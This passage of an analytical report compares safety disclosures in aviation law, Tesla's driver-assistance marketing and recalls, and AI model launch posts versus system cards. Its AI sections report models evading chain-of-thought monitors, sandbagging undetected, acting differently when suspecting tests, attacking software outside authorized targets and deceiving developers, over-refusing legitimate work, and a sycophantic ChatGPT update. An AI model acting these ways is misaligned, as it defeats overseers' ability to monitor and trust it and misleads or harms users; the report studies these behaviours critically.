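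Congress also addressed the assumption about pilots' reactions. It gave the FAA two years to write rules requiring applicants for amended certificates to assess significant changes using "realistic pilot response times" and to give FAA staff the underlying data. Under such rules, the FAA would have seen the four-second assumption, which Boeing kept in internal documents.

### What pilots and airlines learn

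Most of the Act's disclosure duties require manufacturers to inform the FAA, but one requires the FAA to ensure that pilots' manuals describe any system that acts without a pilot's command and give procedures for when it fails or operates incorrectly. Under this rule, an FAA official would have had little discretion to approve a request from Boeing to remove MCAS from the crew operations manual.

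Pilots would not necessarily learn from the manual that a system is new, or how it differs from the one on their previous aircraft. Differences training is meant to teach them this, but this provision does not mention it. The disclosure provisions also contain no separate duty to inform airlines. That omission may matter less than it seems, since Southwest had a description of MCAS for four years before the Lion Air crash and its pilots never received it.

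### Limits on handing work to company employees

The FAA relies on manufacturers' employees to do much of its certification work. The Act amended the section of the U.S. Code that allows this to restrict delegation for any feature whose failure, alone or combined with others, could be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA may not delegate the finding that such a feature meets its standards, or the review of the feature's safety assessment, until it has validated the assumptions about human behaviour. It can still delegate tasks it considers routine.

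The restriction only postpones delegation, and it does not apply to new features whose failure could not cause serious harm. For MCAS, the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption before letting Boeing approve the safety assessment. An FAA engineer who knew about the simulator test would almost certainly have questioned the assumption, but one who did not might have found it reasonable. The limit on delegation therefore works much better if the maker obeys the duty to disclose.

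Disclosure duties apply "notwithstanding a delegation", and the FAA reads this as requiring applicants to report to the agency itself. Boeing's staff cleared their 2013 plan for describing MCAS with a colleague authorized to act for the FAA. Under the proposal, telling that colleague would not count as disclosure. The FAA made an exception for existing aircraft, whose makers need not resubmit information they have already given to their own in-house certification organizations. Some information about older designs may therefore never have reached anyone outside the company.

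### Penalties

A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In setting the amount, the FAA must consider how long the company knew the information without disclosing it, and its culpability, past violations and size.

The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, equals what Boeing would have owed Southwest for each aircraft if the MAX had required simulator training. In the earlier example, emphasising MCAS as new had an expected cost of $100 million from that contract alone. Even if discovery were certain, a fine for one violation would be 1% of that. The FAA could count several violations, but it would need a hundred at the maximum fine to match the expected cost.

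The Act probably does more to change a maker's incentives by basing the review on what the system does. A company that obeys the law can no longer avoid the review by describing the system modestly, so it has less reason to do so. The FAA also keeps its power to refuse or revoke a type certificate, which would cost a maker far more than the fine.

The law also penalises individuals. If someone acting for the maker knowingly makes a false statement about any of the required information, the FAA must revoke that person's airline transport pilot certificate, the licence needed to captain an airliner, and may also fine them. Revocation would be a serious threat to a company's technical pilots, who often deal with the FAA on manuals and training, but it would not affect an engineer without a certificate. The penalties also apply only to false statements. The staff who chose in 2013 to describe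 MCAS as an addition to speed trim might have escaped them, because that description was technically accurate.

### What the FAA had done by late 2026

The FAA has so far carried out the disclosure duties mainly through temporary guidance. The first version, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (2023), took effect almost three years after the Act and was due to expire on 19 November 2024. The FAA issued the second version about four months after that date, on 17 March 2025, and cancelled it a year later. It issued the current version a week after the cancellation, on 24 March 2026.

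The current guidance advises applicants to mark safety-critical information in their certification plans and update it at agreed milestones. The FAA states in the notice that the guidance is not legally binding.

The rule proposed in January 2024 would be the binding version. Two industry groups, the Aerospace Industries Association and the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, asked for 90 more days to comment. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2024) extended the comment period by 45 days, to 9 May 2024. In March 2026 the FAA said it was still working on the rule. No final rule on disclosure appears in the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, last updated on 15 September 2026.

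The delay in issuing a binding rule could weaken enforcement. Congress ordered the FAA to require disclosure and let the agency choose the form and timing. Until the FAA issues one, a company accused of disclosing something too late could argue that it had no deadline. Congress amended the same section of the U.S. Code in May 2024 but did not change the disclosure duties.

The FAA has also not finished carrying out related parts of the Act. Congress wanted it to begin revising the Changed Product Rule by the end of 2022, but the agency is still reviewing that rule. The FAA did issue a final rule in August 2024 that standardized how applicants assess the safety of aircraft systems.

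This revision could matter more to a maker than any duty to disclose. Congress told the FAA to decide how far certain design features should rule out an amended type certificate. These include a new or revised flight control system, and a physical change that affects the aircraft's stability enough to need new software. The MAX's engines and MCAS fit the second description fairly well. A maker in Boeing's position might then have to apply for a new certificate, whatever it called the software. Congress also asked the FAA to consider an age limit beyond which nobody could amend a type certificate.

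In June 2026 the FAA proposed a broader update of its standards for airliners and their engines. The Department of Transportation described the proposal as "deregulatory and relieving", because applicants would need fewer special conditions and exemptions. The FAA expects safety to stay the same or improve. If the general standards catch up with modern designs, fewer features will count as novel, so fewer will come to the FAA's attention through special conditions. A trigger based on effects would then matter more, because it also applies to familiar systems.

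### Burden, volume and judgement

Manufacturers already have to submit large amounts of technical material, and a new disclosure duty could simply add to it. The FAA expects the extra cost to be minimal because applicants already provide most of this information when they show that a design meets its standards. This reasoning addresses the concern about cost, but it also suggests that the rule would add little new information. The FAA says the benefit is that it would receive the information earlier, directly from the manufacturer, and clearly labeled.

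The safety-critical label may be more useful than it sounds. Boeing spread its description of MCAS over several certification documents. Marking every passage about an automatic nose-down command as safety-critical would have made those passages easier to find, though readers might still not have connected them.

Over-reporting remains a risk. Under the Act, applicants must disclose "any" details of systems that act without a command, and the FAA proposed changing this to "all" so that applicants could not be selective. A cautious company might respond by marking almost everything as safety-critical, since it could be fined for leaving something out but not for including too much. An important change could then be as hard to notice among safety-critical entries as it was among ordinary ones.

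The FAA has tried to limit the volume of disclosures. Makers would not have to resubmit old information, and would have to report later changes only if they were material. Under the current guidance, the FAA does not want makers to report speculative design changes until they are more likely than not to go ahead. This seems sensible, although a maker that is in no hurry to disclose a change can delay deciding on it. The single document at the start of an amended certification protects better against excessive volume, because it separates what is changing from what stays the same. Later changes, such as the strengthening of MCAS, are harder to keep visible.

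JDA Solutions, an aviation consultancy, objected in *Congress’ 2020 mandate for safety critical information in July 2023 Notice* that Congress had modelled the categories so closely on MCAS that they might miss the next dangerous system. It put more faith in experience, expertise and judgement than in the categories, and suggested that any seasoned FAA engineer who came across an unknown system like MCAS would investigate it at once, however it was labelled.

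The first point is partly right, since the duties covering systems that act without a pilot's command and software that corrects handling do look like a description of MCAS. But the duties covering severe failures and safety assessments apply to any system, including those unrelated to flight controls. The appeal to judgement is less convincing as an account of what happened on the MAX, because the FAA's engineers could not have known from experience that Boeing had raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

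## Tesla's driver assistance, advertised beyond what it could do

Drivers pay thousands of dollars for software that steers their cars, whereas no airline would have paid extra for MCAS. The US carmaker Tesla charged $8,000 for its Full Self-Driving package in October 2020, when it began testing the software on city streets, and $12,000 from January 2022, according to the Deccan Herald. As in an airliner, a human has to supervise the automation and take over when it fails, but Tesla gains by making the automation sound new and capable. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so a bold name triggers no review before sale, and drivers need no training to use a new feature. In the earlier model, *b* is therefore large and *t* is close to zero.

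### What the software did and what drivers had to do

Tesla has used the name Autopilot since 2014. From 2015, Autopilot could keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead. In 2016 Tesla began selling "Full Self-Driving Capability" (FSD), which was at first largely a promise of future software. Tesla said on its website that cars built from October 2016 already had the hardware needed for full self-driving.

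The software for city streets arrived four years later, in October 2020, when Tesla gave a test version to a small group of customers (Hetzner, 2021, *Musk aims to roll out full self-driving to Tesla owners this month*). This version, FSD Beta, was on about 54,000 US vehicles by January 2022 and about 363,000 a year later.

The driver's duties hardly changed in that time. In October 2021 Tesla told drivers to use FSD Beta only if they would "pay constant attention to the road", according to release notes reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla 2021.36.5.2 Software Update* (2021). In its early 2022 notes, Tesla required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and it suspended the software for anyone whose inattention had caused it to switch off five times. A driver who read these notes would have known that the car could not drive itself, despite the product's name.

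### California's case against the names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, began investigating Tesla's advertising in May 2021. It filed a complaint in July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), and expanded on its allegations in November 2023. The DMV objected to the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability, and to a statement on Tesla's website that the company had designed the system to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

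Tesla replied that the DMV had known about both names since Tesla introduced them, and had implicitly approved them by taking no action. Tesla also said that the state's advertising rules violated its right to free speech. Boeing's lawyer similarly argued that the FAA had known about MCAS. Neither company's argument about what its regulator knew addresses what the driver or pilot understood.

Tesla's better defence was that its owner's manual and website made the need for supervision clear, a position reported in Liedtke's *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license*. But for nearly four years the website also carried a video that appeared to show a Tesla driving itself, and the judge cited the video as evidence against the company.

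The judge, Juliet Cox, heard the case over five days in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla. She wrote that the name Autopilot "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as Electrek (2026) reported. She also found the name Full Self-Driving Capability misleading, because it led buyers to believe something about the car that was technologically and legally wrong, according to the Daily Dot.

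Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted her findings in December 2025 but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and said it would suspend the dealer licence for 30 days unless Tesla dealt with its use of "autopilot" within 60 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" while the case was pending.

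Tesla met the deadline, and in February 2026 the DMV confirmed that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had also discontinued the Autopilot feature itself throughout the US and Canada, according to Carscoops (2026). This may have suited Tesla commercially, since Autopilot had come as standard and FSD costs extra.

The penalty was small compared with what Tesla may have earned from the names. FSD now typically costs $99 a month, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), or $1,188 a year. If the name attracted 50,000 drivers (an invented figure) who would not otherwise have subscribed, it would bring in about $59 million a year. The DMV case cost Tesla only its legal fees, and the order made it give up one word it had used for more than a decade. Lawsuits over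 crashes are a larger threat. In 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash with Autopilot engaged and ordered it to pay more than $240 million.

Tesla still disputes the ruling. On 13 February 2026, four days before the DMV announced that Tesla had complied, the company sued to overturn the decision. It argued that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser and had not proved its case about consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

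Buyers have had more trouble than the DMV in holding Tesla to its advertising. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of Californians sue together over the hardware claim. The judges said the buyers could not show that they had all seen the claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. A regulator is better placed than buyers to police a product name because it can act against an advertisement without tracing who read it.

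### A more modest name for Europe

In October 2026 Tesla began calling the same product "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites and in its manuals, while keeping "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the US. European countries, unlike the US, must approve such a system before drivers can use it. The Dutch regulator had approved a more restricted version in April, stressing that a car with the software "is not self-driving". Regulators in several countries had called the old name misleading, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Drops 'Full Self-Driving' Name For 'Assisted Driving' In Europe* (2026).

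Tesla needs at least 15 of the EU's 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, to vote in its favour on 15 December. If it loses, the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have granted will lapse. France's transport minister said on 4 December that his country would vote in favour.

Tesla made other concessions besides the new name. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported that Tesla had tightened its monitoring of drivers and cut the maximum by which they could set the car to exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, that lowers the maximum setting from 75 to 55 km/h.

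Boeing and Tesla both chose more modest words when they needed a regulator's approval. Boeing described MCAS in a way that made a new function sound routine, while Tesla gave its software a more accurate name, because the old one had overstated what it could do. Makers that need approval thus have a reason to describe their products modestly, but this makes the descriptions more accurate only if they would otherwise exaggerate.

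### The cars that rolled through stop signs

Tesla's software also changed how its cars behaved in traffic. On 20 October 2020 an update to FSD Beta introduced a "rolling stop", which let a car pass through a junction with stop signs on every approach without halting. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the company listed seven conditions that all had to hold:

- the driver's settings had to allow it
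- the junction had to be an all-way stop
- the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph, about the speed of a jogger
- the car had to detect no relevant moving vehicles nearby
- it had to detect no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby
- visibility had to be good enough
- every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less

Tesla had told owners about the rolling-stop feature by October 2021. In its release notes for FSD Beta 10.3, it announced driving profiles that let drivers "control behaviours like rolling stops", along with following distance and lane changes. Tesla named the three profiles Chill, Average and Assertive, and wrote on the car's screen that a car in Average or Assertive "may perform rolling stops". It is unclear whether Tesla had told its first testers a year earlier.

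The press reported on the profiles in January 2022. Tesla met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, on 10 and 19 January to discuss the feature. On 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles, and it filed its report a week later. It disabled rolling stops through a software update, so owners didn't have to take their cars to a garage.

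In its report, Tesla called the recall voluntary and recorded no formal finding by NHTSA. In acknowledging the recall, NHTSA described the problem as the car entering an all-way stop junction without first stopping, which could increase the risk of a crash. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). But Tesla told owners in a letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had decided a safety defect existed.

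Some observers thought the regulator had gone too far. 4brad's *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* argued that NHTSA had in effect forced the recall, and called this a "very bad new power". The feature let the car roll through stop signs only slowly and under certain conditions, and many human drivers do the same at an empty junction. But two of the conditions depended on the car detecting other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and Tesla was asking drivers to supervise the software because it could miss things.

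The recall made public far more about the feature than the release notes had, including the speed and the conditions. US law requires a carmaker to report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of deciding that it exists, whatever the feature is called and whether or not it is new. The trigger in the 2020 aircraft law also depends on what a system does. But the carmaker reports only once it regards the behaviour as a defect, which took 15 months in this case.

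Tesla recalled FSD Beta again in February 2023, this time on all 362,758 US vehicles that had it. Fortune (2023) reported that the software could still fail to stop completely at some junctions, or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. In the release notes for the fix, Tesla described specific changes in behaviour, such as how the car decided whether to stop at a yellow light.

### Not knowing about a system and trusting it too much

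Most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed, whereas a driver who overestimates FSD knows the system is there but may not be watching when it makes a mistake. The driver may already have the right information, in a manual or on the screen, but give it less weight than the product's name.

A Tesla can mislead its driver both through exaggerated advertising and through new behavior the driver doesn't know about. A rolling stop might have surprised a driver who had never read the release notes as much as MCAS surprised a pilot. Airlines have to give pilots differences training when they change aircraft, but an update can change how a Tesla behaves overnight without any training for its driver.

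There is some evidence that a driver-assistance system's name affects what drivers believe about it. For *What's in a name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, asked about 2,000 drivers what they thought would be safe to do while using five such systems. He gave them the systems' names but not the makers or any description. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others, including Cadillac's Super Cruise, which did allow hands-free driving.

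Teoh's survey measured opinions, and most of the people he asked had never used the systems. Many had probably heard of Autopilot in the news, so the name may not explain the whole difference. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues (2022) later surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems for the same institute. They found that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of people using Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

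Super Cruise users were the most inclined to treat their cars as self-driving, although the name does not suggest that they are. Names therefore seem to have the most influence on people who know little else about a system. The system's design and months of uneventful driving may influence regular users more. Neither survey can show how many crashes a different name would have prevented.

### Making companies prove their claims

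The law usually deals with exaggeration by requiring companies to substantiate their claims. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* (1984), advertisers must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim, express or implied, before they publish it. How much evidence they need depends partly on the harm a false claim could do.

Under such a duty, Tesla would need evidence that its cars could complete trips without any action by the driver before advertising that they could. Saying that it had "designed" the system to do so should not remove the need for evidence, since most readers would take the sentence as a description of the car. Tesla could at most have published its hardware claim as a forecast, because nobody could test in 2016 whether a car's computer and cameras would be sufficient for software that did not yet exist.

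A product name is too short to include qualifications, so it needs its own rule. Section 24424 of California's Vehicle Code, in force since 2023, bans names and marketing that would lead a reasonable person to believe that a partly automated car is autonomous. It also requires the seller to give buyers a notice of what each partial automation feature can and cannot do, including when a software update adds the feature.

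These rules work best when a company overstates what its product can do. They would have done little about MCAS, because Boeing made no claim about it to pilots that anyone could have asked it to prove. They would not have prevented Tesla's rolling stops either, because Tesla described that feature accurately to the owners who could switch it on. But the pedestrians and other drivers at the junction had no say in whether it was on and no reason to read the release notes.

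## What AI launch announcements say and what system cards say

Tesla's buyers had to weigh a product name against a manual. An AI developer's customers have a launch post and a much longer system card, and comparing the two shows which facts the company chose to advertise. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. These two releases are only examples, and another pair might look better or worse.

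A company can advertise itself as careful, report that a model has become safer on some test, or report that a model has become less safe. All of these count as talking about safety, but only the last clearly works against sales. A developer could therefore write about safety at length and still play down its models' problems.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions safety in its first sentence, which introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". An aligned model does what its developer and users intend. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model the company's "most aligned model ever" on television.

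OpenAI supported this with a test result in the introduction. It built the test after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved while working on very hard hacking problems. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and measures how often it attacks something outside the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

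Most of the post is about capability. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles on which Sol had scored 7.8%. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

The post's benchmark tables have 40 rows, 34 on capability and six on alignment. Astra beat Sol in all 38 rows that give a score for both. OpenAI included five capability benchmarks on which Astra trailed an Anthropic model, but no row in which Astra was less safe than Sol.

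These tables contain little evidence for the claim to be the world's most aligned model. Only one of the six alignment rows includes another company's models. That row reports OpenAI's internal test of how often a model causes harm while operating a computer, on which Astra scored 2.4% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.5%. Google's model has no score in any of the six rows. If "aligned" counts as an objective claim under US advertising rules, a regulator might reasonably ask for more evidence.

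The main safety regression concerned Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI uses automated monitors to check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so a model that leaves less evidence there is harder to supervise. OpenAI disclosed in one paragraph near the end of the launch post that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, "based on tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring".

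OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was less reassuring. It called the decrease "substantial" and described its findings as only "largely" based on tests of that kind. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that had access only to that reasoning. Astra could also deliberately underperform when asked to, without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI warned that if future models declined in the same way, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

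The following table shows where OpenAI put some of its main findings.

| Finding about Astra | Launch post | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in capability | Introduction, most sections and 34 of 40 benchmark rows | First sentence of the overview |
| No attacks outside the target in the hacking test | Introduction and benchmark table | Alignment section, with limits |
| Reasoning harder to monitor | One paragraph near the end, no benchmark row | Fifth of seven main points, and a section of its own |
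| More signs that the model suspected a test | No mention in the main text | Brief mention in the overview, figures in the alignment section |
| More flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords | No mention in the main text | One sentence in the alignment section |
| Attacks on outside software in a government institute's simulations | No mention in the main text | Section on external testing |

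Astra's good results are harder to interpret because it showed signs of suspecting a test, and a model may behave better when it suspects one. OpenAI re-ran 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and Sol in a simulation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, but Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so test awareness probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

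Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found signs of test awareness in 50.6% of samples at Astra's highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw over three days of testing were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

The UK's AI Security Institute found behaviour that is hard to reconcile with the 0% in OpenAI's introduction. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked open-source software outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In some runs it invented identities to deceive the software's developers. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute is still studying how much this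 affected Astra's behaviour.

The institute and OpenAI ran different tests, so their results do not contradict each other, but they show that a zero on one test can establish little. OpenAI added a warning about this to the system card on 9 September, six days after launch. The figure in the launch post's introduction has no such warning.

OpenAI did not conceal the decline in monitorability, which it reported in every document about Astra's safety that it published on launch day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the system card, covers the decline in the fifth and longest of its seven points. Even in the launch post, the paragraph on the decline comes directly before the description of the monitoring it weakens, where a careful reader would want it.

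eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in the week of the launch, treated the safety disclosures as more consequential than the advertised gains. Other coverage emphasized OpenAI's own claims. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web (2026) noted the next day that his claim had drawn most of the attention.

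### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens only with examples of capability: software migrations that the company's engineers could not otherwise have completed, three working electronic devices and two solved problems in the physics of black holes. The section on safety and alignment is sixth of eight, after those on coding, cybersecurity and science.

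Safeguards appear earlier, in the introduction, because they are the reason the release has two names. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, follows a similar order, describing six uses for the model before the safeguards. Its table covers 14 benchmarks, none of which measures alignment or resistance to misuse. Yet in the common questions at the bottom, Anthropic warns that people could misuse the model's capabilities to "create wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons". Few companies put such a warning on a sales page. Anthropic also uses it to explain why the model will pass many of customers' biology and cybersecurity questions to a weaker one.

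The system card covers much more that a buyer might want to know, including attempts to escape test environments, honesty, and how far the model can control its written reasoning. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card section by section and quotes its findings from an exercise on biological threats. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research with only shallow relevance.

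On the product page, Anthropic recommends the same model for technical work "where judgment and accuracy matter most". Both statements could be true, since the failures were in biology and the recommendation covers coding, scientific research and finance. But a scientist who read only the product page would miss a limit directly relevant to scientific research.

A system card can report a result without giving readers the means to check the conclusion. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk, but complained that outsiders could not tell what score would have counted as reaching it. He rejected Anthropic's judgment that the model had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds, citing an estimate by METR, an evaluation group, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as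 much as 3.

Anthropic's guide for software developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, describes some of the model's everyday limits. It lists ways the model behaves differently from earlier ones and offers advice for each. For example, the model may end its turn before the work is done, or repeat existing code instead of merging it. Customers would soon have noticed these problems themselves, as with Fable 5's refusals.

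### Choosing a flattering comparison

A developer can also make a model look safer by choosing what to compare it with. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 included a mild example. In the launch post's paragraph on alignment, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In the system card, Anthropic made the same comparison but added that Mythos 5 was slightly behind Mythos Preview, an earlier model released to only a few organizations.

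The card also disclosed worse responses to conversations about suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in child safety. Anthropic wrote that it had largely dealt with these problems by changing the standing instructions for its own app, claude.ai. That fix would not by itself reach other companies' products that use the model, so those companies had more reason than most to read the card.

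The newsletter Interconnects objected to where another disclosure appeared. Its article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* said that users are notified when the cybersecurity and biology filters are triggered, which it found frustrating but consistent. It called the safeguards on developing advanced AI models "the damaging part of the safety story" and complained that the system card put them "under the fold". Anthropic had written that it was worried about speeding up AI development as a whole. These safeguards hardly matter to most customers, but for an AI researcher they could be the most important change in the release.

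### The airline comparison

Anthropic's business depends partly on its reputation for safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, often speaks about the dangers of AI, and corporate buyers take the company's attention to safety as a sign that its models are less risky than competitors'. In the earlier model, *b* is positive for this kind of message.

Some people think the strategy is a mistake. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, published in Fortune, Gioino (2026) argued that airlines learned long ago not to advertise safety, because the word makes people think of danger. She cited the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements. Pan Am broke with this in the 1980s by promoting its security during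 a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, said this finally convinced the industry to give up the word "safe".

Gioino thought Anthropic was making Pan Am's mistake. One of Anthropic's television advertisements showed a burning house, a crowd being scanned by facial recognition and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked, "Can AI be trusted?" Altman said he had thought it was satire. Gioino accepted that such warnings reassure engineers, investors and business customers, but argued that they make the general public think all AI is dangerous, including Anthropic's.

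This is one journalist's argument, and its weakest part is the evidence about AI. She cited polls in which nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, and more than three-quarters of Americans trusted it only rarely or sometimes. The polls show that people distrust AI, but not that Anthropic's warnings caused the distrust. Amodei blames the industry for not delivering enough of the benefits it has promised, and the polls fit his explanation just as well.

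A difference in regulation also weakens the comparison with airlines. Passengers can ignore safety when they choose a ticket partly because a regulator has already approved the aircraft and set training requirements for pilots. An AI developer's customers usually have no such approval to rely on, so they have more reason to ask about safety and to reward a company that has an answer.

If Gioino is right about the public, Anthropic might still gain from its advertisements, because it would get the extra business customers but share the harm from any general fear of AI with its competitors.

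Her account also separates advertising from disclosure. Airlines stopped advertising safety but kept the safety briefing, which the law requires, and turned it into short films and songs that still told passengers where the exits were. An AI developer could likewise stop advertising its concern for safety and keep publishing detailed system cards, though it might put less effort into them if safety no longer helped sales.

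### Warnings that advertise power

A company that warns that its model is dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful. On 7 August 2026, almost four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. Anthropic had earlier called its first Mythos model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient. It released a public version with new safeguards less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A sceptic could see both warnings as early publicity.

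De, Lima and Zou (2026) make a broader version of this complaint in *What is Safety?*, a critical discourse analysis of 75 safety documents from three companies that make AI chatbots. The method is a close reading of how language creates authority and assigns responsibility. They found that the companies presented risk as broad, urgent and in need of constant monitoring and testing. The companies spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments without making clear who would be accountable. The researchers argue that this language makes the companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight.

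The study is about how companies talk about safety in general. It was not designed to measure how often they report that a model has got worse, and its method cannot show that any company chose its words for commercial reasons. Astra's system card only partly fits the researchers' description. OpenAI included the AI Security Institute's account of malicious behaviour and Apollo's doubts about its own reassuring results, both of which critics could use. But OpenAI published them in its own document, and Apollo had only three days to test.

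The best reply to the sceptics is that the warnings came with real drawbacks for OpenAI and its users. The Next Web reported that Astra's cyber capability delayed its release. Before launch, OpenAI said it would at first give only a group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities. The public version refuses to write demonstration attacks, even for people defending their own systems, and its safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

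Anthropic's safeguards made Fable 5 look worse in some independent tests. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reported that Fable 5 came first on one widely used index when an older model answered the questions Fable 5 refused. Its standing dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's data storage rules would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

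A company that only wanted publicity could have issued the warnings without most of these restrictions. But the restrictions don't rule out a marketing motive, because a sincere and expensive warning can still attract customers.

In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model had become much better at hacking and that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Both changes are dangerous, but only the first is impressive. OpenAI gave hacking its own section and five benchmark rows, and gave monitoring one paragraph and no rows. This may be because customers need to know which security tasks the model will refuse, while few of them will ever read its reasoning. But the difference is also consistent with OpenAI giving more space to the danger that helps sell the model.

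## Two unannounced changes, in ChatGPT in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

Developers publish a system card with a new model, but when they update models and tools already in use, customers may get only a line in the release notes or nothing at all. In 2025 one such update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and in 2026 a series of them made Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, worse. OpenAI and Anthropic later published detailed explanations, which let readers compare what each company knew with what it told people.

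### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it sought the user's approval at the expense of candour. ChatGPT told a user who jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

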